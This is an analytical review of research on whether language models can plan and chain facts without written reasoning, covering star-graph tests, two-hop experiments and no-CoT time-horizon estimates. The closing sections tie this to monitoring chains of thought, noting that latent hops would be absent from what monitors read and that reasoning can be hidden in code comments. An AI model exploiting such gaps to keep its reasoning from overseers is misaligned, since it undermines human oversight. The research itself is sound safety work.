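In the study's most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues took the copy of each model trained on the hardest shape it had mastered and tested it on depths from three to ten with no further training. All the models were near perfect at depths up to the one they had trained on, and all but Qwen 2.5-7B beat guessing at least one step beyond it. Qwen3-32B, trained only at depth five, still beat guessing at eight. GPT-4o did so four steps past its training depth, which would be nine, although the study's headline figure is eight.

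The same models learned nothing when the researchers trained them directly on depth six, even though GPT-4o could handle depth-six graphs after training on depth five. The network is the same in both cases, so it must be capable of the computation, but the researchers' training on depth six didn't lead it to that computation. Xu and colleagues distinguish this ceiling on discovery from a ceiling on generalization, and they take the first to be the main bottleneck.

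The researchers also looked at the models' mistakes on graphs that were too deep for them. Many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it, such as 68 where the answer was 12. These made up 95% of all errors in Qwen 2.5-7B. A model guessing among the neighbours of the start would not make these errors, and the researchers found no such pattern in models whose training had failed. They infer that the model finds the right branch by working back from the goal but stops too early.

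A simpler explanation is possible for Qwen 2.5-7B. It had trained only on graphs where the answer lies two links from the goal, so it may have learned to always go back two links, which would produce exactly this error on a deeper graph. That would mean it lacked a rule for when to stop, not that it was unable to take another step. The models trained at greater depths can't have been using a fixed count, because they were also near perfect on shallower graphs, where a fixed count would overshoot. They also made a smaller share of on-branch errors. Xu and colleagues guess that larger models learn several strategies at once.

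### Signs that the network works backward

In the small transformer, the researchers directly measured how the final position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, divided its attention among the links of the graph. If it divided its attention equally, the correct branch would get 1/k of it. A network that traces the path back from the goal should give that branch more.

In the runs that failed at depth four, the correct branch's shares of attention were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for two, three, four, five and ten branches, almost exactly what equal attention would give. In the successful runs at depth three with three or more branches, the correct branch got substantially more than an equal share. With four or five branches, the lower layers attended to the goal, and higher layers attended to links closer and closer to the start. With two branches, even the successful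 model divided its attention equally, perhaps because it was using elimination.

This is decent evidence that the small network backtracks, but it could be stronger. Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and watched the answer change, whereas Xu and colleagues only observed where attention went. Xu and colleagues also compared only searching outward from the start with tracing back from the goal, both of which take m sequential steps. Saparov's path-merging takes far fewer steps, and much of it happens at the positions of individual nodes, so Xu and colleagues could have missed it by measuring only at the final position. The attention evidence comes from the 1.6-million-parameter model alone, so the case for backtracking in the large models rests on the errors those models make.

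### Writing the steps down, then removing them

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backward from the goal to the answer, one node at a time. Every Qwen model learned this within about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, almost without error. The small transformer also mostly succeeded, but failed completely on a few of the wider graphs.

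This control shows that the models could read the graph and understood the task. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed training, it doesn't measure latent planning.

The researchers then tried to train the small transformer to do the written steps silently. It began by writing the full backward path, and they removed nodes from the beginning of that text in stages until it wrote only the answer. On graphs with two branches, the model reached a depth of six with perfect skill. The same network had reached half that depth when trained on answers alone, so the earlier ceiling was again not a limit on what it could compute.

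With three or more branches, though, the technique did not get the model past depth three. At depth seven, the model got every graph wrong, whatever the number of branches. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small network's limited capacity. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, but Saparov's network was also small and got much further, with far more training examples and attention in both directions. Those differences might also explain the failure.

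### Starting with easier problems

If discovery is the bottleneck, training that starts with easy problems should raise the limit considerably. Six months later, a team that includes Saparov tested this in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). They gave models logic problems made of sentences such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", with invented words in place of the real categories. The models had to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The deepest problems had two chains of deductions leading away from the same starting fact, much like star graphs with two branches.

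At each stage of training, the problems had lookaheads from one up to a maximum, which rose by eight once the model solved 98% of them. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the largest Qwen3 model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. If it merges paths as Saparov's network did, it would need only eight doublings to cover that distance.

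The comparison group trained on the full range of depths from the start. It stalled at about 45% when the maximum depth was 256. When the maximum was 128, it too reached 98%, though it used up to about twice as much computation. So the careful ordering was needed only for the deepest problems. For the rest, including some easy problems in the training data may have been enough, which fits both Frydenlund's diagnosis and Xu and colleagues' explanation of Saparov's results.

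The amount of training also differed, however, so the increase from 5 to 256 shouldn't be credited entirely to easier problems. Qwen3-0.6B processed roughly 70 billion tokens to reach 256, according to the paper's formula for training compute, while Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their Qwen models on at most 10,000 graphs. Nobody has yet trained a model that much on a single depth.

Huang and colleagues also found that progress slowed as training went on. They fitted curves that level off and estimated where each model would stop:

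| Model | Estimated maximum lookahead |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 235 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 324 |

The Pythia models share the same training data and differ mainly in size, so within that family a bigger model seems to have a higher ceiling. These numbers are extrapolations, and Pythia-2.8B had actually reached 133 when its training ended. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a general claim that scale does little for latent planning. They are compatible with the narrower claim that scale does little for what models discover from equally hard problems.

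### What follows for reading models' reasoning

In the body of their paper, Xu and colleagues conclude that if the same limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write out complex plans, and people can continue to monitor what they write. In an appendix, they go further and say their work confirms that "externalizing reasoning is indeed a fundamental necessity". Their experiments don't support this stronger claim, because the same network failed at depth six after one kind of training and succeeded after another. The need to write therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

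The argument for monitoring then depends on how models are trained in practice. Xu and colleagues point out that developers of leading models mostly reward either the next token or a written chain of thought, and don't use methods designed to teach latent planning. But hardly any real training set contains problems of only one depth, and ordinary text is full of easy cases that could help a model learn harder ones. Huang and colleagues note that problems with a very large lookahead are rare in real data, and the same scarcity held back the network that Saparov and colleagues trained on random graphs. Natural training may therefore leave latent planning shallow, but a developer could deliberately add more deep problems. Developers also have a commercial motive to do so, since a model that looks further ahead before each written step takes fewer wrong turns and can produce a shorter chain of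 thought.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that star graphs are a single, highly symmetric task. They see the symmetry as an advantage, because a model that can't discover a strategy in such a clean setting seems unlikely to do so in a messy one. But they also concede that proofs and programs contain partial cues that might help a model past the bottleneck. If so, planning is harder to learn on star graphs than on most tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* took a quite different approach, looking for internal signs of upcoming words while Qwen3 models wrote ordinary sentences. Models that plan have features that represent a word like "accountant" and cause them to write "an" before it instead of "a". This ability grew with size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but choosing the right article requires planning only one word ahead.

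The researchers also emphasise that they couldn't fine-tune the strongest models. They argue that the ceiling is unlikely to vanish abruptly in those models, since prompting and fine-tuning gave similar depths wherever they could compare the two. They can't rule out that more training data would raise the ceiling, although they doubt that data alone would be enough. GPT-6 Astra later scored perfectly on ten-hop lookups. Those chains had no branches to choose between, so the result doesn't refute a ceiling of seven on star graphs, though according to Frydenlund following the chain is the hard part. Using broader tests, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019.

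## The view that only invented facts give clean evidence

A star graph puts everything the model needs in the prompt. Much of what people ask models about is instead stored in the weights, and correct answers to questions about these real facts are harder to interpret. A model that immediately names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have first identified the performer as John Lennon. But the answer may also have appeared in that form in the training data, or the model may associate Ono with the song. To rule out these shortcuts, a tester would have to search all of the training data, which is rarely practical.

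Invented facts prevent a model from answering by memory or association. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text connects Russ with Showing, so if the model can immediately say where Russ's spouse was born, it must have combined the two facts. Balesni and colleagues built their experiments on this argument. A success shows that the network can combine facts without writing out the link between them, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the artificial set-up may be the cause.

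### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains like this one, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. They turned every fact into a question and answer and phrased each pair in 30 ways. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct (an open model from Meta), Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these pairs. For 450 chains, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the训练 data included only the separate facts, and they tested the models on the combined question.

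In the CoT condition, the researchers prompted the model to answer step by step, so it could write that Russ is married to Hay before naming the city. In the no-CoT condition, they prompted it to give only the answer. For the two open models, they also blocked every token that couldn't belong to a valid answer.

All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write the link, but performed at chance when they couldn't. Accuracy can miss a weak ability, so the researchers also checked how much probability the open models gave to the right city. These models gave it about the same probability as cities shuffled at random among the questions, so they showed no preference for the right answer.

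The researchers tested whether the model failed because it stored the birthplaces in lower layers than the marriages. They trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. Even if the layers were random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers then added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the spouse in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training chains but not for the test chains. They acknowledge that this signal rewarded the network for finding the spouse, not for using the result.

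Llama did answer some combined questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Putting sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts hardly lowered its accuracy. Facts about three other chains lowered it more, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. But this success isn't clean evidence, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing in turn lets a model connect Russ with Showing directly, which is the kind of association that invented facts were meant to exclude. Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation.

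Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with those of ten other chains. It couldn't have learned a direct association in advance, but it also didn't have to recall anything from its weights, because it could attend to both facts in the prompt.

### Are fine-tuned facts a fair test?

The main objection to relying on the failure with two invented facts is that a model may store fine-tuned facts differently from facts learned in pretraining. Finland appears in many contexts in the pretraining data, while Hay appears only in facts about one marriage and one birthplace. The model's failure with Hay may therefore be weak evidence about what it can do with Finland.

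Earlier work gives some grounds for this worry. In a 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, models memorised invented biographies almost perfectly during pretraining. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they scored close to zero on questions about the other half. Varying the biographies during pretraining improved the results, so how a fact is presented in pretraining can determine whether a model can use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Recall predicted relatively poorly which facts were active. This weakens the check that Balesni and colleagues relied on, since perfect recall of both facts doesn't show that the model can use them.

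Balesni and colleagues reply that they used 30 phrasings of each fact to prevent rote learning, and that the models could reason with the facts when allowed to write. But writing "Hay" puts the name back into the bottom layer as an ordinary token, so success with written reasoning doesn't show that the network can use its internal version of Hay. The researchers also point out that pretrained and fine-tuned facts share a weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't get from B back to A. However, two kinds of storage can share one weakness and still differ in other ways.

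Balesni and colleagues' better reply is an experiment that combined an invented fact with a natural one. It extends a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which showed that a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can name the language spoken in John Doe's city. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked it about real properties of that language, such as who created it.

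The models knew the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. Without CoT, they answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, a little under a third of what they would have achieved if they had always combined the facts they knew. Results varied widely between subjects. The models may occasionally have guessed a country from a name, since one fictional person born in Finland, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has a Finnish surname. That can't explain their success on programming languages. Balesni and colleagues call the result definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, and it is strong evidence that models can use a fine-tuned fact in such reasoning.

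They couldn't fully explain why models fail when both facts are invented but succeed when only one is. They guess that the bridge entity, here Hay, has to play two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to output "Hay", but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input, in the form the network normally uses when it reads a name. The two forms may not match.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found direct evidence of such a mismatch. Shi fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on changed facts about existing subjects, such as a new country of citizenship for a person, and then asked two-hop questions that relied on those facts, such as who that country's head of state is. The models stated the new facts almost perfectly but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions. They had answered 51–54% of the same questions with their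 original knowledge.

Shi then replaced the network's activations at the words describing the country with the activations from reading the country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from below 30% to about 55%. Inserting activations for an unrelated country didn't have this effect. The part of the network that looks up the head of state was therefore working, but fine-tuning had given it the wrong input. Shi also changed the fine-tuning so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" produced nearly the same activations as the country's name. The models then answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions correctly without having been trained on any.

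The objection is at least partly right, because ordinary fine-tuning hid more than half of what these models could do. But the model already knew every bridge entity in Shi's tests from pretraining. The effect of fine-tuning may therefore explain why Balesni and colleagues got only 20% with one natural fact, but it doesn't explain chance performance with two invented ones. The comparison with original knowledge is also imperfect, since a model may have memorised some of those answers.

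### How much data and depth each hop needs

One way around the objection is to train a network from scratch on an invented world, so that it learns all its facts in the same way. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, did this with GPT-2's smallest architecture, which has 12 layers. Their larger world had 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data contained every fact and a random selection of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other questions of the same length. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where the world didn't contain enough different questions:

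| Training questions | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | – | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100 |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions. In a world with half as many people and relations, three hops required five times as many questions as two, and four hops required 20 times as many. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, although three chain lengths are weak evidence for that pattern. Larger versions of GPT-2 had the same problem, as did the original GPT-2, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text.

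The number of possible questions grows even faster, because every hop multiplies it by 20. Two million training questions cover only an eighth of the possible four-hop questions in the larger world, so a model that gets the rest right has learned a method for answering them. The model needs so many examples mainly because of the variety of questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

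The number of layers also affects how many hops a network can follow. The researchers changed activations in one layer at a time and found that the network looked up the intermediate people in order, with the first in the lowest layer and later ones in higher layers. In a preliminary test in the smaller world, a three-layer network scored 96% on two hops, 55% on three and 38% on four, while a five-layer network scored at least 95% on all of them. Looking people up in sequence is less efficient than the path-merging that Saparov and colleagues found, where each layer can double the distance covered. Merging may be harder here because the links are stored in the weights rather than given in the prompt.

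Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for k hops:

```
L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)
```

Here p is the number of bits used for each activation, d is the width of the network and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the network's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, and it covers the worst case over possible sets of relations. It supports the claim that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it is far too loose to predict a planning horizon. For a network with GPT-2's width, 12 heads and 16 bits per activation, the bound requires a second layer only after more than a million hops.

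Starting with easier questions greatly reduced the training data needed. Networks trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop learned the four-hop task with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Counting the 132,000 easier questions, that is about a ninth of the data. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less, whereas Huang and colleagues found that mixed training was enough for all but their deepest logic problems.

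### Facts the model has never had to combine

In the two-hop training set that Yao and colleagues used, each second-hop fact appeared in about ten questions on average. The test questions were new, but the model had already trained on questions that used almost every fact as part of a chain. Hay's birthplace, by contrast, never appeared in a training question that combined it with another fact.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) introduced a design that separates these cases. The training data states every fact on its own but uses only some of them in two-hop examples. After very long training, models can combine the facts used in those examples in new ways, but fail on facts they have only seen alone. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) refined the test by varying whether the first or second hop uses a fact seen only alone.

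Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used this refined test to find out what goes wrong inside the network. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities and kept 5% of the facts out of its 273,600 two-hop examples. They also trained a looped version that ran four layers twice:

| Facts practised in two-hop examples | Standard network | Looped network |
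|---|---|---|
| Both | perfect | 100% |
| Only the second | improves late in training | 97% |
| Only the first | near chance | 97% |
| Neither | near chance | 84% |

The standard network found the bridge entity by about layer 5, leaving the second lookup to the layers above. But those upper layers had never had to look up an unpractised fact, because when the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's activations from those in layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as activations instead of words, and accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had been failing.

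This could also explain the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. In their mixed test, the invented fact came first and the natural one second. Pretraining probably included many sentences that required the model to get from a description of a programming language to its creator, which would have given it practice at the second step. When both facts were invented, the model had no such practice. If this explanation is right, models should fail when a natural fact is followed by an invented one, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that order.

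A standard network may therefore need two copies of a fact, one in its lower layers for direct questions and another in its higher layers for use in a chain. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found some support for this by comparing how much information networks of different sizes could learn. A looped network can use one copy twice, which fits Subramani's guess about why looping helps Astra. Looping helped less on sentences made from real-world data, where looped networks got 62–66% of the questions right when they had practised neither fact.

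Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, set a stricter test. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities each and trained networks on every fact from both, but on two-hop examples from only the first. No entity in the second world had ever served as a bridge, which is also true of Hay. A standard network, a looped one and a more elaborate looped design each answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second world correctly. Looping may have failed here because the ratio of two-hop examples to facts in the first world was only two, compared with about seven in the data Zhang and colleagues used.

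Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a set of looped networks that turn their prediction of the bridge entity into its ordinary input form before running the layers again. This is like writing a name down and rereading it, except that the network produces no text. Two of the three versions answered almost every question after being trained only on the final word of each sentence. When the researchers passed on the raw activations instead, one of these versions still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time but answered almost no questions about the unpractised world. This is good evidence for the mismatch between outputs and inputs that Balesni and colleagues suspected.

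Real language models train on every word, and when the networks were trained this way, the ability didn't last. The most successful version reached an average peak of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end of training. It could still recall all the single facts and usually identified the bridge entity, but it had become worse at using that entity. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the second hop but didn't find the cause. Their networks were tiny and trained on only one sentence pattern, so larger models may behave differently. Still, a model that knows both facts but can't combine them may have been able to do so earlier in its training.

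### Two-hop reasoning after ordinary pretraining

The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* also uses invented facts, but it states them in the prompt, so poor storage can't explain the near-chance results. Fine-tuning wasn't involved either. The study covered 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, including several designs that replace attention with a more compact memory. Every type of model scored within five percentage points of the 33% expected from guessing, except the largest transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Changing the wording, or asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years, didn't help.

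These results seem to conflict with Llama's success on facts in the prompt. But Llama 3 8B is a finished chat model, while *Physics of Language Models* tested models straight after pretraining. Meta also trained its models for much longer, using about 15 times as many tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. Both findings can hold if the skill emerges late, as *Physics of Language Models* proposes. Each of that paper's largest runs cost about $100,000, so few researchers can train models long enough to see when the skill becomes reliable.

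*Physics of Language Models* recommends that developers add simple two-hop examples to pretraining data well before the trillionth token, while the model is still learning most of what it knows. A model that learned to take two hops for each step it writes would omit half of its hops from the text that a monitor reads.

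## The view that known facts and maths problems show growing ability

Testing models on invented facts prevents shortcuts, but it also requires them to use knowledge that they acquired in an unusual way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, returned to testing models on facts they already know and tried to rule out shortcuts through the choice of questions. Greenblatt also tested them on maths problems, which require calculation as well as recall. In both tests, the best models of 2025 did far better than older ones.

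### Chains of facts linked by numbers

Greenblatt wrote a program that assembles questions from templates. It starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. It then uses that number to pick out something else: the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a certain Oscar or Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number. Further templates lead from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from a prizewinner to their year or day of birth.

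One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, the 34th state is Kansas, and the motto of Kansas is "Ad astra per aspera".

Linking facts by number makes a shortcut unlikely, since few texts about selenium (element 34) would mention Kansas (the 34th state). Greenblatt also avoided steps such as "the 17th US president", because that phrase appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a network can treat the two as the same, which turns two hops into one. Each template has so many possible answers that a model always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

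To check the questions, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 each hop separately, and it got 99.7% right. It got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could write out its reasoning. So when Opus 4.5 fails without written reasoning, the cause is rarely a missing fact or a badly worded question. These checks don't cover older models, whose low scores may partly come from facts they never learned.

In the no-CoT test, an answer counted only if the model gave it at once. These are the results in percent:

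| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question) raised the figures for Gemini and Opus. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used the prompt to suppress it and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong.

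GPT-4 scored no better than chance on three hops, while Gemini scored far above it. But newer models didn't always do better, since Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini kept a little over half of its accuracy when the chain grew from two hops to three. If it had kept the same share from three to four, it would have scored about 19% on four hops.

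Such a sudden drop could mean that the network runs out of layers. Another possible explanation is that the longest chains also contain some of the most obscure facts. A four-hop question needs a second number from the middle of the chain, and the templates' only sources for one are a prizewinner's birthday and a state's number of counties, which few texts mention.

Two further experiments suggest that recall is the weak step. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer to each hop, so that it could look the facts up in the prompt. When the problem and tables were repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The network can evidently do several lookups in a row, at least when each requires only matching one piece of text to another. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a standard network may store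 a fact in layers too low for the later steps of a chain to use.

In the other experiment, Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about elements and states, which seemed more familiar. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually good at recalling prizewinners, and this version left out questions about them. A score in hops therefore depends on which facts the tester chose, and a different choice could even change how two models rank.

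### Gao's prediction

In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have difficulty combining facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this into a question on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether a model would be able by 2026 to immediately give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Euler's age at death. The answer is 92 + 76, or 168. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for this sum 128 times each, and both were right every time.

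Gao had also set a harder question, which asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. With filler tokens, Gemini got this right 80% of the time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

A question that has been public for three years is weak evidence by itself, because its answer may be in the training data. Greenblatt therefore generated many similar questions. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to convert the sum into the name of an element, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%.

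The size of that fall shows how little the easier question requires. A network can answer it by recalling both numbers in parallel and adding them, but to name the element it must do another lookup after the addition.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve as "yes", but conceded that Gao probably hadn't meant to allow worked examples in the prompt, which Gemini needed. The evidence is strong for the easier question, but for the harder one it comes entirely from Gemini, the model whose reasoning Greenblatt couldn't simply turn off. In September 2026, Subramani found one of Gao's markets still at 68%, months after it should have closed, and couldn't recall any compelling evidence that a model before Astra could do the task.

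Greenblatt also tried longer sums, with up to ten facts. Models did better on these than on chains with the same number of facts, as expected if they can recall facts in parallel, but the advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had predicted. Many wrong answers were close. With six facts, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total three times out of four, although the totals were typically near 300. Marking close answers as wrong considerably understates how much the models recalled correctly.

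### From maths scores to minutes

The mathematics test uses 907 competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a US contest for middle-school pupils, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a recent Harvard–MIT tournament. Most require little insight beyond basic algebra. Greenblatt avoided better-known contests because models appeared to have memorised many of the answers. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 45% without it.

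The 45% is hard to interpret, because adding easy problems to the set would raise it. Greenblatt therefore converted scores into time horizons with a method that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had developed for software tasks. The curve of success against human time is a logistic one, shaped like a flattened S:

```
P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b · (ln t − ln h))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here t is the human time for a problem, P(t) is the model's chance of solving it, b sets how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of b. The fitting software looks for the values of h and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

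Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 20% of 16-minute problems. A curve with h = 4 and b = 1 fits perfectly, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8 and 1/(1 + 16/4) is 0.2, so the model's horizon is four minutes. A better model that solves 80% of two-minute problems, 50% of eight-minute problems and 20% of 32-minute problems has a horizon of eight minutes. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as much progress as going from 30 minutes to an hour.

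In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The 3.5-minute estimate doesn't depend on extrapolation. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times between three and four minutes, so the curve crosses one half where there is plenty of data.

### Whose minutes they are

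No one timed people on these problems. Instead, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take the median participant in the AIME, an invitational exam for strong US high-school students. Greenblatt thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but acknowledged that real human times would be better. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 both did steadily worse on problems with longer estimated times, which gives the estimates some support. But this evidence is partly circular, because Opus 4.5 may give longer estimates for problems that are hard for it, and the same problems may be hard for Opus 4, a closely related model.

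How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every estimate were twice the true time, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay at nine months. If the estimates were about right for easy problems but increasingly exaggerated for harder ones, the doubling time would be too short, because better models solve harder problems and their horizons would be exaggerated more.

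Ward and colleagues, including Greenblatt, later used measured human times where they could. They tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and estimated that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. When they used only the benchmarks with measured times, the central estimate hardly changed, at 349 days, but a commenter on the study pointed out that the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days, or from under six months to over five years.

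The same team also tried a measure that doesn't involve people. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and measured the question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. The agreement with the human-time trend makes it less likely that bad time estimates created the growth, but it doesn't show that a minute of human time represents the same difficulty in every subject.

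### Too few long problems, too much arithmetic

Greenblatt looked mainly for problems that take an AIME participant between one and ten minutes. There were too few problems under half a minute to fit a curve for weak models such as GPT-3.5, and few long enough to test a model much better than Opus 4.5.

Readers also questioned the wider study's results on long tasks. One noticed that Opus 4.7 seemed to do well on tasks under a minute, poorly on five-minute tasks, and well again on tasks of an hour. Another found that only one benchmark in the main analysis had tasks longer than half an hour, and it measured how well a model could spot sabotage in records of another model's actions. Ward and colleagues replied that their trend barely changed when they dropped any single benchmark or included longer tasks from outside the main analysis. The second reader accepted this but noted that some of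 those longer tasks let a model write code, where it can hide reasoning in comments. The reader also pointed out that resampling the same benchmarks can't reveal a bias in how the researchers chose them. For example, if a third of the tests were about baseball players' birthdays, a model that memorised birthdays would seem to have made great progress, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

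Arithmetic may cause a bias of this kind in Greenblatt's set. The problems contain a lot of arithmetic, which people do slowly and networks can do very fast. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a pure arithmetic benchmark but only 3% on KenKen, where the sums are easy but the solver has to find numbers that satisfy many constraints at once. The time people spend multiplying could therefore inflate a model's horizon without any gain in planning.

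Greenblatt thinks mathematics is especially serial compared with other mental work, since each step tends to depend on the one before. If so, a horizon measured on mathematics could understate what models can do in other areas. The two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has separated them on this set of problems.

### How a change of tasks moves a trend

METR's own horizons show how much can depend on the choice of tasks. They use the same curve, but measure how long a software task an AI agent can complete when it is free to write out its reasoning. When METR revised its tests, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different testing software, but that accounted for only a small part of the resulting change in the horizons.

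Many of the horizon estimates changed for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

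Most of these changes were within the original margins of error, and most of the tasks were the same in both versions. A completely new set of tasks could have changed the trend more. Greenblatt's nine-month estimate comes from a single type of problem, and Ward and colleagues' estimates ranged from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. The evidence that horizons have grown is much stronger than the evidence for how fast they double.

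### What happened in 2026

For a while after December 2025, the horizon hardly changed. Ward and colleagues put GPT-5.5's at about three minutes in June 2026. OpenAI's system card for Astra then included a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which measured no-CoT horizons on competition mathematics of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. At one doubling every nine months, a horizon of 3.5 minutes in December 2025 would not have reached 31 minutes until the spring of 2028. Ward and colleagues' median forecast was about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

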